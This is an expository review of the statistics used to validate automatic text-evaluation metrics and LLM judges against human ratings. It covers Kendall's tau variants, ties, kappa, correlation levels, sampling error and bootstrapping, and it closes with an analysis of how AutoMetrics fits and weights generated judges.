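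Tie calibration chooses the threshold on the same data it uses to score the metric. Deutsch and colleagues defend this as a way to compare metrics fairly, but the threshold may not suit other data. Between the 2021 and 2022 Chinese–English data, the share of human ties rose from 23% to 41%, and the best threshold for one year worked poorly for the other. The ties can also be inconsistent. With a threshold of 1, scores of 1 and 2 are tied, and so are 2 and 3, but 1 and 3 are not.

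Ties also mean that 50% is no longer the natural baseline for pairwise accuracy. In the English–German data, a dummy metric that tied every pair had an accuracy of 53.4%, because people had tied so many of them. The best real metric reached 60.5%. Reports of pairwise accuracy should include the dummy's score. Otherwise, readers may take 60% for mediocre ranking when much of that accuracy comes from predicting ties.

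### What translation researchers use now

WMT adopted the proposal. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) used tie-calibrated pairwise accuracy to assess how well metrics score individual segments. To assess how well metrics compare whole translation systems, they used soft pairwise accuracy, which accounts for how certain it is that one system is better than another. For each pair of systems, the same significance test is run on the human scores and on the metric's scores. The pair's score is 1 minus the difference between the two p-values, so p-values of 0.02 and 0.10 give a score of 0.92.

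Ordinary pairwise accuracy scores each pair of systems 1 or 0, even when the two are almost equally good. Lavie and colleagues found that ordinary and soft pairwise accuracy ranked the metrics similarly, but the soft version separated them into 20 statistically distinct groups, compared with 10 for the ordinary version. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) traces the change at the system level from Pearson's correlation, which a few unusual systems can dominate, to pairwise accuracy and then to the soft version.

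Researchers, however, have not agreed on a single statistic. IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, a 2026 competition on spoken-language translation, uses soft pairwise accuracy for systems but tau-b for segments. In its call for entries, WMT (2026) said it would rank metrics by their correlation with human scores at both levels but did not name a coefficient.

One of the inventors of tie calibration has since criticised it. In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, Dilanni and Deutsch (2025) object that pairwise accuracy, like tau, ignores how much two translations differ in quality. Both measures penalise a metric as much for misordering two nearly identical translations as for preferring a terrible translation to an excellent one. For each pair of translations of the same text, they propose taking the difference in the metric's scores and the difference in the human scores, then calculating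 Pearson's correlation between the two across the pairs from all texts.

As a test, Dilanni and Deutsch used a metric that is given only the translation, not the original text. It can detect clumsy wording but has little chance of catching a mistranslation, so it ought to rank low. It came sixth out of 26 metrics under tie-calibrated accuracy and sixteenth under the new statistic. They also ranked second and third rounds of human ratings as if they were metrics. For English–German, these came fifth and eighth under tie-calibrated accuracy, but first and second under the new statistic. Both results support the objection, if one accepts that people should beat the automatic metrics. However, a single extreme score can distort the new statistic much more than it distorts pairwise accuracy.

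### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes

With votes, every two descriptions that got the same vote are tied. Suppose people like n₁ descriptions and dislike n₀, and the metric never gives two descriptions the same score. Only the n₁n₀ pairs that combine a liked description with a disliked one can be concordant or discordant. Let AUC be the chance that the liked description in such a pair outscores the disliked one. (The letters stand for "area under the curve", after a graph that people use to assess classifiers.) Then

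C − D = AUC × n₁n₀ − (1 − AUC) × n₁n₀ = (2·AUC − 1) × n₁n₀

People separate n₁n₀ pairs, and the metric separates all n(n − 1)/2. The denominator of tau-b is the square root of the product of these two numbers, so

tau-b = (2·AUC − 1) × √(n₁n₀ / (n(n − 1)/2))

The square root limits how high tau-b can go, even for a metric that scores every liked description above every disliked one. If the shop's 80 votes split evenly, 1,600 of the 3,160 pairs combine a liked and a disliked description, and the maximum tau-b is 0.71. If people liked 72 descriptions and disliked 8, the maximum would fall to 0.43. A metric with an AUC of 0.77 would have a tau-b of 0.38 on the balanced votes and 0.23 on the unbalanced ones, even though it was equally good at telling liked descriptions from disliked ones.

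Ryan and colleagues report a tau of 0.38 on the product-description votes, which were almost evenly split. If this is tau-b, the default in Python's SciPy library, the AUC is about 0.77, meaning the metric would score a description people liked above one they disliked about three times in four. If the figure were tau-a, the AUC would be about 0.88, and if it were gamma, about 0.69.

A judge that can only pass or fail a description is not subject to the ceiling, because its scores also contain ties. Suppose it passes 31 of 40 liked descriptions and fails 31 of 40 disliked ones. Its AUC, counting each tie as half a success, is 0.775, and its tau-b is 0.55. A metric with decimal scores and the same AUC would have a tau-b of only 0.39. This matters for the AutoMetrics results because the baseline judge scores product descriptions 0 or 1, while AutoMetrics produces a weighted sum. If both correlations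 are tau-b, the comparison favours the baseline and understates AutoMetrics' advantage on this task. Reporting the AUC for tasks with votes would avoid the problem.

### Spearman, Pearson and whether tau is conservative

Pearson's r measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Spearman's rho is Pearson's r calculated on ranks instead of scores, with tied items sharing their average rank. For the five descriptions, r is 0.86, rho is 0.82 and tau-b is 0.74.

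Ryan and colleagues describe tau as a conservative estimate compared with the other two. Tau is usually the lowest of the three, but it measures something different, so a lower number does not mean a more cautious claim. When two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution, a formula links them exactly:

tau = (2/π) × arcsin(r)

For jointly normal scores, an r of 0.5 corresponds to a tau of 0.33. The two values describe the same strength of association on different scales, so the lower tau is not a more conservative estimate. The table gives the equivalents, including those for Spearman's rho, which has a similar formula.

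| Pearson's r | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 0.7 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 86% |

Outliers affect tau less than they affect Pearson's r. In an example from Deutsch and colleagues, adding a single point far from the rest raises r to 0.99, while tau is 0.82. Outliers can also push r below tau. Suppose a formatting error turns the soap's metric score from 0.9 into 90. The order of the five descriptions doesn't change, so tau-b is still 0.74, but r falls from 0.86 to 0.62.

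Tau also exceeds the Pearson correlation in some published results. Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation*, tested metrics for code on CoNaLa, a set of Python tasks for which developers had rated the generated solutions from 0 to 4. ICE-Score, an LLM judge that rates a program's correctness directly, had a tau of 0.59 and a Pearson correlation of 0.30. Anyone who took tau as a lower bound on the Pearson correlation would have greatly overestimated the linear relationship between ICE-Score's scores and the developers' ratings.

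The right coefficient depends on how the scores will be used. Tau or pairwise accuracy suits a team picking the better of two prompts, which needs the order to be right. If a team averages scores over many outputs, the size of the differences must also be right, which favours Pearson. Deutsch and colleagues advise reporting both kinds of coefficient when order and size both matter. Spearman falls between tau and Pearson because it ignores the size of the gaps between scores but penalises an item more heavily the further its rank is from where people put it.

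### Averaging the coefficients

For ease of comparison, Zhou and colleagues average tau, rho and r into a single figure for each metric. The average is hard to interpret because it has no meaning of its own, such as a share of pairs or closeness to a line, and very different metrics can have the same one. Their CoNaLa results include an example:

| Metric | Tau | Spearman | Pearson | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
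| ChrF++ | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| ICE-Score | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| SWE-Judge | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

ChrF++ measures how many short runs of characters a program shares with a reference solution. Its average correlation is as high as ICE-Score's, but ICE-Score ranks the programs much more like developers do. Zhou and colleagues report that SWE-Judge, their metric combining several LLM judges, beats every earlier metric on CoNaLa by at least 27% in average correlation. Nearly all of its lead over ICE-Score comes from Pearson. Its tau is 0.603, against 0.593 for ICE-Score, so a team that wanted to rank programs would gain almost nothing by switching from ICE-Score.

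On another of their datasets, where developers rated bug fixes from 0 to 1, all three coefficients for SWE-Judge are 0.775. This is probably because the ratings and the judge's scores each take only two values, which makes tau-b, rho and r mathematically identical, so their average counts one result three times.

### Harsh judges and absolute agreement

A metric can correlate perfectly with human ratings without ever giving the same score. Suppose people rate five descriptions 5, 4, 4, 3 and 2, and a judge scores each one a point lower, at 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1. Tau-b, rho and r are all 1. But if a shop publishes every description that scores 4 or more, it would publish three using the human ratings and only one using the judge's.

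This harshness doesn't affect rankings, and a team with some human ratings can easily correct it by adding a point to every score or lowering the pass mark to 3. But a team that sees an excellent correlation may never check for it. The same problem can arise when a team replaces one judge with another, since a fall in the average score may mean only that the new judge is stricter.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement on the scores themselves. It compares the observed share of identical scores, P_o, with the share expected by chance, P_e, if each rater kept using each score as often as before but assigned the scores at random:

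kappa = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

The harsh judge never matches the human score, so P_o is 0. Chance would produce matches 20% of the time, which makes kappa −0.25. This basic version counts a one-point miss the same as a three-point miss. Weighted versions give partial credit for near misses, and a common one, which penalises the square of the difference, gives the same judge 0.68. Reports should therefore name the version of kappa they use, as they should for tau.

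Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, used kappa as a second step after correlation. They had 54 models compare 1,994 answers from question-answering systems with correct reference answers. Three trained annotators did the same, scoring each answer 0, 0.5 or 1. A judge passed the first step if its Pearson correlation with the annotators' average score was at least 0.80, and 36 models passed. The researchers then calculated kappa between each of these judges and each annotator, and compared it with the annotators' average kappa with one another, which was 0.801. Of the 27 judges they kept, 23 were within one standard deviation of the human average and four were above that range.

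To explain why judges should be tested on both correlation and kappa, Han and colleagues describe an imaginary judge that scores 0.3 points too low, with a correlation of 0.95 and a kappa of only 0.45. The need is less clear among their real judges. The 20 that did best on kappa were all among the 21 with the highest correlations, so for the better judges kappa added little to correlation. A judge has little room to be consistently harsh when it checks answers against a reference and chooses from only three levels, but more when it scores writing from 1 to 10 without a reference.

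The number of judges that pass also depends on a fairly arbitrary cutoff. If Han and colleagues had required a judge to score no more than half a standard deviation below the human average, 18 would have passed. With a limit of 1.96 standard deviations, 33 would have. That standard deviation comes from just three values, one for each pair of annotators. Han and colleagues are also unsure whether the four judges that exceeded human agreement are more reliable than people or are oversimplifying difficult cases.

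Kappa also depends on the sample. If people and a judge each pass half of the descriptions and agree on 90% of them, kappa is 0.80. If each passes 90% and agreement is still 90%, kappa is only 0.44, because chance alone would produce 82% agreement. A low kappa can also reflect disagreement among the people. On CoNaLa, where SWE-Judge had a Pearson correlation of 0.71 with the developers' combined ratings, its average kappa with individual developers was only 0.24, but the developers' average kappa with one another was 0.26. On a set of code summaries, the judge's kappa with people was 0.05, well below the people's already low 0.16 with one another.

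## Why one metric can have several correlations

Even when researchers use only Kendall's tau, the same metric scores and human ratings can give a value of 1, 0.2 or −1, depending on which outputs they compare with one another. Tau also depends on the range of quality in the sample and, in small samples, on chance.

### Levels of comparison

Suppose the shop has three description-writing systems, A, B and C, and has each of them describe a soap and a lamp. People rate the six descriptions from 1 to 10, and the metric scores them from 0 to 1:

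| Prompt | System | Human rating | Metric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soap | A | 9 | 0.6 |
| Soap | B | 6 | 0.5 |
| Soap | C | 3 | 0.4 |
| Lamp | A | 8 | 0.9 |
| Lamp | B | 5 | 0.8 |
| Lamp | C | 2 | 0.7 |

For each product, the metric ranks the systems as people do, so tau is 1. But the metric scores every lamp description above every soap description, whereas people rated each system's lamp description one point below its soap description. Pooling the six outputs gives 15 pairs. The six same-product pairs are concordant. Of the nine pairs that mix products, three are concordant and six are discordant, so the pooled tau is (9 − 6) / 15 = 0.20.

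Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, distinguish four levels at which researchers correlate scores:

| Level | Calculation | Tau in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Pool all the outputs | 0.20 |
| Input | One correlation per prompt, then average | 1 |
| System | Average each system's scores, then correlate the averages | 1 |
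| Item | One correlation per system across prompts, then average | −1 |

Which correlation to use depends on the decision. A team choosing the best of several drafts for one product needs the input-level correlation, and a team choosing a system needs the system-level correlation. If the shop publishes every description that scores at least 0.65, it needs the pooled correlation. That threshold would accept all three lamp descriptions, including the one people rated 2, and reject all the soap descriptions, including the one they rated 9.

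Pooling can also make a useless metric look better than it is. The 2024 WMT competition included a metric that scores a translation using only the source text, so it gives every translation of a text the same score. At best it can predict which texts are hard to translate. Dilanni and Deutsch report that its pooled Pearson correlation with human scores for English–German was 0.262, compared with 0.149 for BLEU, a long-established metric that counts word sequences shared with a reference translation. Within source texts, the source-only metric's correlation was 0.

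An input-level correlation requires several outputs per prompt. The EvalGen data has only one description for each of its 100 products, so any tau computed on it compares descriptions of different products and may partly reflect how easy each product is to describe.

Gao and colleagues tested how much the choice matters by combining the four levels with Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations, then applying the 12 resulting measures to 32 metrics on six datasets. On SummEval, no two measures produced the same ranking of the metrics, and changing the level usually altered the ranking more than changing the coefficient. They also split each dataset's prompts in half at random and checked whether each measure ranked the metrics similarly on both halves. Pooled Pearson was the most consistent, with an average tau of 0.77 between the two rankings, compared with 0.49 for system-level Kendall.

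Gao and colleagues count this consistency in favour of pooled Pearson, but the source-only translation metric shows that a pooled correlation can consistently reward the wrong thing. The test also disadvantages system-level correlation because each dataset contains only 5 to 16 systems.

### One judge, five sources of answers

A pooled correlation can hide large differences between the systems that wrote the outputs. Nagarkar, Bogachev and Sharoff (2026), in *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?*, had five small models answer 50 statistics questions. PhD students graded the answers for correctness, explanation and reasoning. Models then graded them too, using the same rubric and a reference solution. These are the values of tau for the weighted grades of two judges:

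| Answers written by | Mistral judge | DeepSeek judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| LLaMA, original | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA, fine-tuned | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Mistral, original | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| Mistral, fine-tuned | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| All five, pooled | 0.48 | 0.30 |

The Mistral judge is the fine-tuned Mistral model. Its tau of 0.63 on its own answers means it ordered about 81% of pairs as the students did, compared with only 65% for the original LLaMA's answers. The DeepSeek judge did little better than chance on the original Mistral's answers. Both judges agreed with people most closely on their own model's answers, although five groups are too few to show a general rule. Nagarkar and colleagues suggest that the Mistral and LLaMA judges do better on stronger models' answers because they are poor at detecting errors. A team grading a new model therefore can't assume the pooled correlation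 will hold for that model's answers.

### Outliers and close contests

Much of the early evidence on how the range of system quality affects a metric's correlation comes from machine translation. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) reanalysed the 2019 WMT competition, which ranked metrics by the Pearson correlation between their average score for each system and the average human score. The English–German data contained 22 systems, two of them outliers. YiSi-2, a metric that compares a translation with its source text, had a correlation of 0.92 across all the systems and −0.01 without the outliers. For English–Kazakh, removing two outliers lowered BLEU's correlation from 0.85 to 0.58.

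An outlier can also hide a metric's agreement with human scores on the other systems. In the Gujarati–English data, most metrics scored one outlying system too high, and removing it raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97. The inflated score is still evidence against the metrics, so Mathur and colleagues advise against reporting only the correlation without outliers. They also identify outliers from the human scores alone. A rule that also used the metric's scores might discard the systems on which the metric fails.

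Easy comparisons raise tau too. Suppose a metric correctly orders 27 of the 45 pairs among ten similar systems, for a tau of 0.20. If two much worse systems are added and the metric ranks them last, in the right order, it gains 21 concordant pairs. Tau rises to (48 − 18) / 66 = 0.45, even though the metric is no better at separating the original ten.

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, examined the opposite case, in which all the comparisons are close. In the recent summarisation papers they surveyed, new systems typically beat earlier ones by about 0.5 points on ROUGE-1, which measures the words a summary shares with a reference. On SummEval, ROUGE-1's system-level tau was 0.45 across all pairs of systems but 0.08 across pairs within 0.5 points of each other. On a second dataset, REALSumm, it fell from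 0.73 to 0. The tau for BERTScore, which compares words by meaning, fell from 0.77 across all SummEval pairs to 0.42 across the closest fifth.

These figures come from very little data. SummEval has 16 systems, which form 120 pairs, and a fifth of those is 24. People may also have rated too few summaries to show which of two similar systems is better. The drop may therefore exaggerate the metrics' weakness, but a team that uses a metric to choose between similar prompts should still test it on similar prompts.

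Soft pairwise accuracy partly addresses close contests because it doesn't treat a near-tie as a clear win. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* after finding that ordinary pairwise accuracy was too coarse. In the 2022 English–German data, 21 metrics shared only 11 distinct accuracy values. Tau has the same problem. With the soft version, every metric had a different value, and 163 of the 210 pairs of metrics differed significantly, compared with 108 with the ordinary version. Its rankings also changed less when Thompson and colleagues removed some of the translation systems.

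A finer statistic can't correct for an unbalanced sample of systems. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) found that the systems in five WMT datasets differed more in adequacy (how well they conveyed the source text) than in fluency, with average score variances of 0.36 and 0.12. Metrics that follow adequacy therefore have an advantage.

To reduce this imbalance, Shayegh and colleagues built artificial systems from the existing translations. One contained the most adequate translation of every text, another contained the second most adequate, and so on. They built a second group in the same way, using fluency. Although the metrics themselves had not changed, CometKiwi XXL fell from first to seventh of 13 metrics by pairwise accuracy on this rebalanced set, while a version of MetricX rose from seventh to third.

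The rebalanced ranking isn't necessarily the better one. No real system produces the most adequate translation every time, and translators may be right to treat adequacy errors as more serious. But the result shows that a metric can rank higher because of the sample it is tested on. If the shop tests its metric on descriptions that are all accurate and differ only in tone, a good correlation is almost no evidence that the metric would detect an invented product feature.

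### Sampling error

Even a sample that matches the intended use gives only an estimate. If the metric and the human ratings are unrelated and neither has ties, tau varies around 0 from one sample to the next, with

variance = 2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1))

For 30 test items, the variance is 130 / 7,830 = 0.0166, and the standard deviation is its square root, 0.13. A worthless metric would have a tau above 0.25 or below −0.25 in about one sample in twenty. The standard deviation is 0.10 for 50 items and 0.07 for 100, so halving it takes roughly four times as many items.

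The error is this large because the 435 pairs formed from 30 descriptions are not independent. Each description appears in 29 pairs, and one odd rating can affect all of them. The 435 pairs carry about as much information as 60 independent ones. If all 435 were independent, the standard deviation would be only 0.05.

Each breakdown by model in Nagarkar and colleagues' study uses only 50 answers. With so few, the Mistral judge's correlations of 0.53 and 0.55 are indistinguishable, but the gap between its 0.30 and 0.63 is probably too large to be due to chance alone.

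The variance formula tests whether there is any relationship at all. For an interval around a tau that isn't 0, a common approximation is

tanh(arctanh(tau) ± 1.96 × √(0.437 / (n − 4)))

With 30 items and an observed tau of 0.40, the 95% interval runs from 0.17 to 0.59. This approximation assumes normally distributed scores, but human ratings on a five-point scale are not normally distributed.

### Repeated runs and different items

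The variation between an LLM judge's runs on the same outputs shows how repeatable the result is, but not how much tau would change with different outputs. For example, a deterministic metric produces the same scores every time, so its tau has an interval of ±0.00 across runs, even if the test contains only five items.

Ryan and colleagues calculate their intervals over five runs. For travel plans, the best existing metric has a tau of 0.074 ± 0.00. The dataset contains 72 plans. Even if all 72 were used for testing, the standard deviation of tau under independence would be about 0.08, which is about as large as the correlation.

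Suppose the shop runs its judge five times on the same 30 descriptions, and the five values of tau have a standard deviation of 0.05. The 95% interval for their mean is about ±0.06. More runs would narrow that interval, but they wouldn't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of descriptions, and a different set of 30 could easily move tau by 0.2. If the metric is generated and each run includes writing new criteria, the five values belong to five different metrics, and a team that plans to keep only one of them needs to know how that one performs.

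### Bootstrapping over items

The bootstrap estimates sampling error without assuming a normal distribution. For the shop's 30 descriptions, it works as follows:

1. Draw 30 descriptions at random from the 30, with replacement, keeping each human rating together with its metric score. Some descriptions will appear twice or more, and others not at all.
2. Compute tau on the draw.
3. Repeat a few thousand times.
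4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

A description drawn twice forms a tied pair with itself. Tau-b excludes such pairs, but tau-a includes them in its denominator, which makes it too low by about one part in 30 here.

Resampling must draw independent units. If the shop has ten descriptions of each product, it should draw products and keep all ten descriptions of each together, because descriptions of the same product are likely to share errors. If it wants to know how the metric will perform on new systems, it should resample the systems as well.

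Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, tested these options on three sets of summaries. They repeatedly split the systems and the source documents in half, computed a 95% interval from one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other. At the system level, the intervals contained that correlation 58% to 70% of the time when only documents were resampled, and 82% to 98% of the time when both documents and systems were.

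Deutsch and colleagues treat 95% as the ideal rate for a 95% interval from one half of the data to contain the correlation in the other half. This is too high because the correlation in the other half is noisy too. If both halves are equally noisy, the rate should be about 83%. By that standard, resampling only documents still gives intervals that are too narrow, while resampling both documents and systems gives intervals that are about right or somewhat too wide.

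The intervals can be very wide. On SummEval, with 16 systems and 100 articles, the interval for ROUGE-2's system-level tau ran from −0.09 to 0.84, so ROUGE-2 might misorder fewer than a tenth of system pairs or more than half.

Scoring more summaries with the metric can narrow the confidence interval for a system-level correlation, even without more human ratings. People rated summaries of only 100 articles, but an automatic metric can score summaries of all 11,490 in the test set. Deutsch and colleagues (2022) used the full set to compute the metric's averages, which narrowed the intervals by 51% on SummEval and 16% on REALSumm. The remaining uncertainty came largely from the human averages. Reducing it requires more ratings or more consistent ones.

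### Comparing two metrics

When two metrics score the same items, their confidence intervals can overlap even though one metric is reliably better. An unusually difficult sample lowers both correlations, and this shared error cancels in the difference between them. Suppose each tau has a standard error of 0.13 and the two estimates have a correlation of 0.8 across samples. The standard error of their difference is then 0.13 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)) = 0.08, so a difference of 0.2 is convincing. With separate samples, the standard error would be 0.18, which is too large for the same difference to be convincing.

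A paired bootstrap computes both metrics' tau on every draw and records the difference. If the middle 95% of the differences excludes 0, this is evidence that one metric has the higher tau. A permutation test instead puts both metrics on the same scale, swaps their scores for each item with probability one half, and recalculates the difference. It repeats this many times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the observed one.

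Deutsch and colleagues (2021) compared the two methods on ROUGE-1 and a deliberately worse version of it that used only a random share of each summary's words. The permutation test detected the difference more often than the bootstrap did. Williams' test, a formula that WMT had used for years, almost never detected it. Deutsch and colleagues expect Williams' test to do better in translation, where correlations are usually higher.

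### What a reported correlation should state

A reader needs the following to interpret a correlation:

- how many outputs, prompts and systems the test contained, and how the researchers chose them
- the level of comparison, and the exact coefficient, including its treatment of ties
- how widely the human ratings varied, and whether the result depends on a few outliers
- a confidence interval, and whether it covers new items, new systems or only repeated runs
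- for a claim that one metric beats another, a paired test on the same items

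## How generated metrics are fitted to human ratings, and the correlations they reach

AutoMetrics turns a task description and a small set of human ratings into a weighted sum of about five scores. It generates candidate judges, retrieves the relevant ones, fits weights to the ratings and writes a report.

### Writing the candidate judges

By default, the system generates 17 judges. For ten of them, a model compares some highly rated outputs with some poorly rated ones and proposes ways the two groups differ. Each difference becomes a separate judge, with a one-sentence criterion and a scale from 1 to 5. One criterion for travel plans is that the itinerary should be "realistic in terms of time, distance, and activity density".

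Five more judges begin the same way, but the model also describes what an output needs to earn each score. The wording of these rubrics can overfit the training data, just as weights can, by picking up accidental details from the rated examples. In the rubric for local culture that Ryan and colleagues publish, the signs of an excellent travel plan include winter illuminations in Sapporo and KFC for Christmas. Both are specific to Japan, but other users in the dataset asked about Kauai, Hong Kong and Yangzhou. A capable judge may treat such details as illustrations.

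The example-based judge's prompt includes outputs that people have rated. To choose them, the system sorts the outputs into five bands by rating, draws five random sets from across the bands, and keeps the set that brings the judge's scores closest to the human ratings. The last judge gets its prompt from MIPROv2, an optimizer that rewrites prompts and tests them against the ratings. For code edits, it produced a prompt about "mission-critical systems" such as medical devices, where a single error could be catastrophic, although the programmers who supplied the ratings had only been deciding whether to accept a suggestion.

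Ryan and colleagues chose this mix after comparing eight kinds of generator on about 30 rating tasks. With Qwen3-32B, the example-based judge had the highest average tau, at 0.32. The prompt-optimised judge averaged 0.29, single-criterion judges 0.28 and rubrics 0.26. Short Python programs written by the model averaged 0.16, but they did better than single-criterion judges on verbosity, which a program can count. The comparison probably contains a copying error, because the rows for product descriptions and for a medical task have identical figures.

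### Narrowing them down

The candidates also include existing metrics from MetricBank, a collection of 48 ranging from BLEU to large reward models. Running all of them takes a lot of compute, and the biggest reward model alone needs about 130 GB of graphics memory. AutoMetrics therefore keeps a short document on each metric, uses the search model ColBERT to find the documents that best match the task, and has a language model choose the final 30 candidates.

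This step often removes few candidates. Four of the five main datasets have no reference answers, and only 19 of the 48 metrics work without one. On those datasets, the 19 metrics and the 17 generated judges make 36 candidates, and the system keeps 30 of them.

On small datasets, AutoMetrics skips the bank and uses only generated judges. The paper recommends this below 80 training ratings, but the released package does it for datasets of up to 100 rows, according to AutoMetrics' *Automatically generate evaluators that approximate human judgements*. If a team trains on 72 of its 120 ratings, for example, the paper recommends skipping the bank, but the package would use it.

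### Partial least squares

AutoMetrics fits its weights with partial least squares (PLS), a regression method for data with many overlapping predictors and few observations. It first standardises every candidate's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then looks for the weights w that

maximise cov(Xw, y)², subject to w₁² + w₂² + … = 1

X holds the standardised scores, with one row per output and one column per candidate, and y holds the human ratings. Xw is the weighted sum of the scores. Without the constraint, larger weights would always give a larger covariance.

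The solution is simple. The covariance of a weighted sum with the ratings is the weighted sum of the separate covariances, and for standardised scores each of those is proportional to the candidate's correlation with the ratings, r. The total is greatest when the weights are proportional to the correlations:

w_j = r_j / √(r₁² + r₂² + …)

If three candidate metrics correlate with the ratings at 0.4, 0.3 and 0, the square root of the sum of the squared correlations is 0.5, and dividing each correlation by it gives weights of 0.8, 0.6 and 0. A final regression converts the weighted sum to the scale of the ratings, which doesn't change the order of the outputs.

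The system ranks the candidates by the size of their weights, keeps the top five and fits PLS again. Because it uses a single component, each weight depends only on that candidate's own correlation with the human ratings, so the second fit multiplies all five weights by the same factor. The procedure is therefore equivalent to choosing the five candidates with the strongest correlations and weighting each by its correlation.

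Finally, the system drops any generated judge with a negative weight, because generated judges are meant to give good outputs high scores. Existing metrics can keep negative weights. On an airline customer-service task, two of the top five judges had negative weights and were dropped. Such removals are a reason for caution about the remaining judges, because if the top five were all useless, unrelated judges, about half would have negative weights and the rest would stay in the metric by luck.

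### Near-duplicates count twice

Ordinary least squares would account for the overlap between candidates, but it needs far more data. With 30 useless candidates and 37 ratings, it would on average explain 30/36, or 83%, of the variation in the ratings. PLS avoids this by ignoring the overlap, so it counts near-duplicates twice.

Suppose the first two candidates above are unrelated to each other, and the model writes the first criterion again in slightly different words. The three correlations with the ratings are now 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, and the weights are 0.62, 0.62 and 0.47. The repeated criterion's share of the total weight rises from 57% to 73%, although the ratings are the same. The weighted sum's correlation with the ratings falls only from 0.50 to 0.48, so a team that checked only this correlation would hardly notice the repetition.

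Two of the five parts of the published travel metric are a rubric called "Cultural and Local Integration" and a criterion called "Cultural and Local Experiences". Their weights are 0.196 and 0.193, which together make up 43% of the total. This share may be large only because the model proposed the same idea twice, so it does not necessarily mean that local culture matters far more to travellers than a feasible schedule, which has 18%.

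The metric for simplified sentences has a similar problem. Two of its five parts concern readability, one concerns conciseness, and one concerns suitability for a general audience. Human raters were also asked whether the simplified sentence kept the original meaning, but of these four parts, only the conciseness criterion mentions this. The fifth part, ParaScoreFree, compares the sentence's meaning with the original but has a negative weight, possibly because it also rewards different wording.

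### Other ways to get criteria and weights

AutoMetrics combines two ideas that other systems use separately, writing new criteria and fitting weights to ratings.

| System | Source of the criteria | Source of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| AutoMetrics | A model, from rated examples, plus existing metrics | Correlations with ratings |
| DnA-Eval | A model, which names three dimensions for evaluating the request | The same model |
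| EvalGen | A model, with a person editing and grading | None; each criterion is a separate check |
| AutoCalibrate | A model, from rated examples | None; the judge gives one score |
| MetaMetrics | Existing metrics only | A regression on ratings |

DnA-Eval needs no human ratings, so it can't overfit them, but it also can't adjust for a particular group of users who dislike long answers. AutoCalibrate, which Yuxuan Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, has a model draft several sets of scoring criteria, keeps those whose scores agree best with human labels, and has the model refine them. Choosing the best of many drafts creates the same risk of chance agreement as choosing the best of many judges.

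*AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026) is a software library that makes it easy to try many generators. It has ten ready-made pipelines that implement published methods for writing and scoring checklists. Zhou and Tan report that the methods align significantly with human preferences and ratings. This agreement could still be weak, because statistical significance is only evidence that it is not zero. A team that tries all ten pipelines and keeps the one that best matches its ratings adds another round of selection.

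### Correlations on five datasets

Ryan and colleagues tested AutoMetrics on 360 simplified sentences rated from 1 to 100, along with the chatbot responses, product descriptions, code edits and travel plans described earlier. Their plain judge received the human raters' instructions, where these existed. They used validation data to choose the best existing metric for each task, and fine-tuned a small language model to predict the ratings. The table gives Kendall's tau on test data, averaged over five runs.

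| Method | Simplified sentences | Chatbot responses | Product descriptions | Code edits | Travel plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best existing metric | 0.246 | 0.327 | 0.193 | 0.138 | 0.074 |
| MetaMetrics | 0.127 | 0.204 | −0.214 | 0.025 | −0.119 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.076 | 0.039 | 0.054 | 0.049 | 0.223 |
| Plain judge, GPT-4o-mini | 0.272 | 0.259 | 0.161 | 0.069 | 0.199 |
| DnA-Eval, GPT-4o-mini | 0.234 | 0.255 | 0.174 | 0.152 | 0.185 |
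| AutoMetrics, GPT-4o-mini | 0.321 | 0.324 | 0.334 | 0.160 | −0.034 |
| Plain judge, Qwen3-32B | 0.294 | 0.334 | 0.272 | 0.025 | 0.276 |
| DnA-Eval, Qwen3-32B | 0.042 | 0.260 | 0.232 | 0.071 | 0.353 |
| AutoMetrics, Qwen3-32B | 0.316 | 0.342 | 0.382 | 0.145 | 0.365 |

With Qwen3-32B, AutoMetrics has the highest correlation with human ratings on every task, but three of its leads are very small. It beats the plain judge by 0.008 on chatbot responses, the best existing metric by 0.007 on code edits, and DnA-Eval by 0.012 on travel plans. The clearest gain is on product descriptions.

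With GPT-4o-mini, AutoMetrics leads on three tasks and falls just short of the best existing metric on chatbot responses. On travel plans its tau is −0.034, no better than random scoring, while the plain judge reached 0.199 without using any ratings. These results contradict Ryan and colleagues' claim that AutoMetrics is "consistently the best option regardless of dataset or underlying model", which their data support for only one of the two models.

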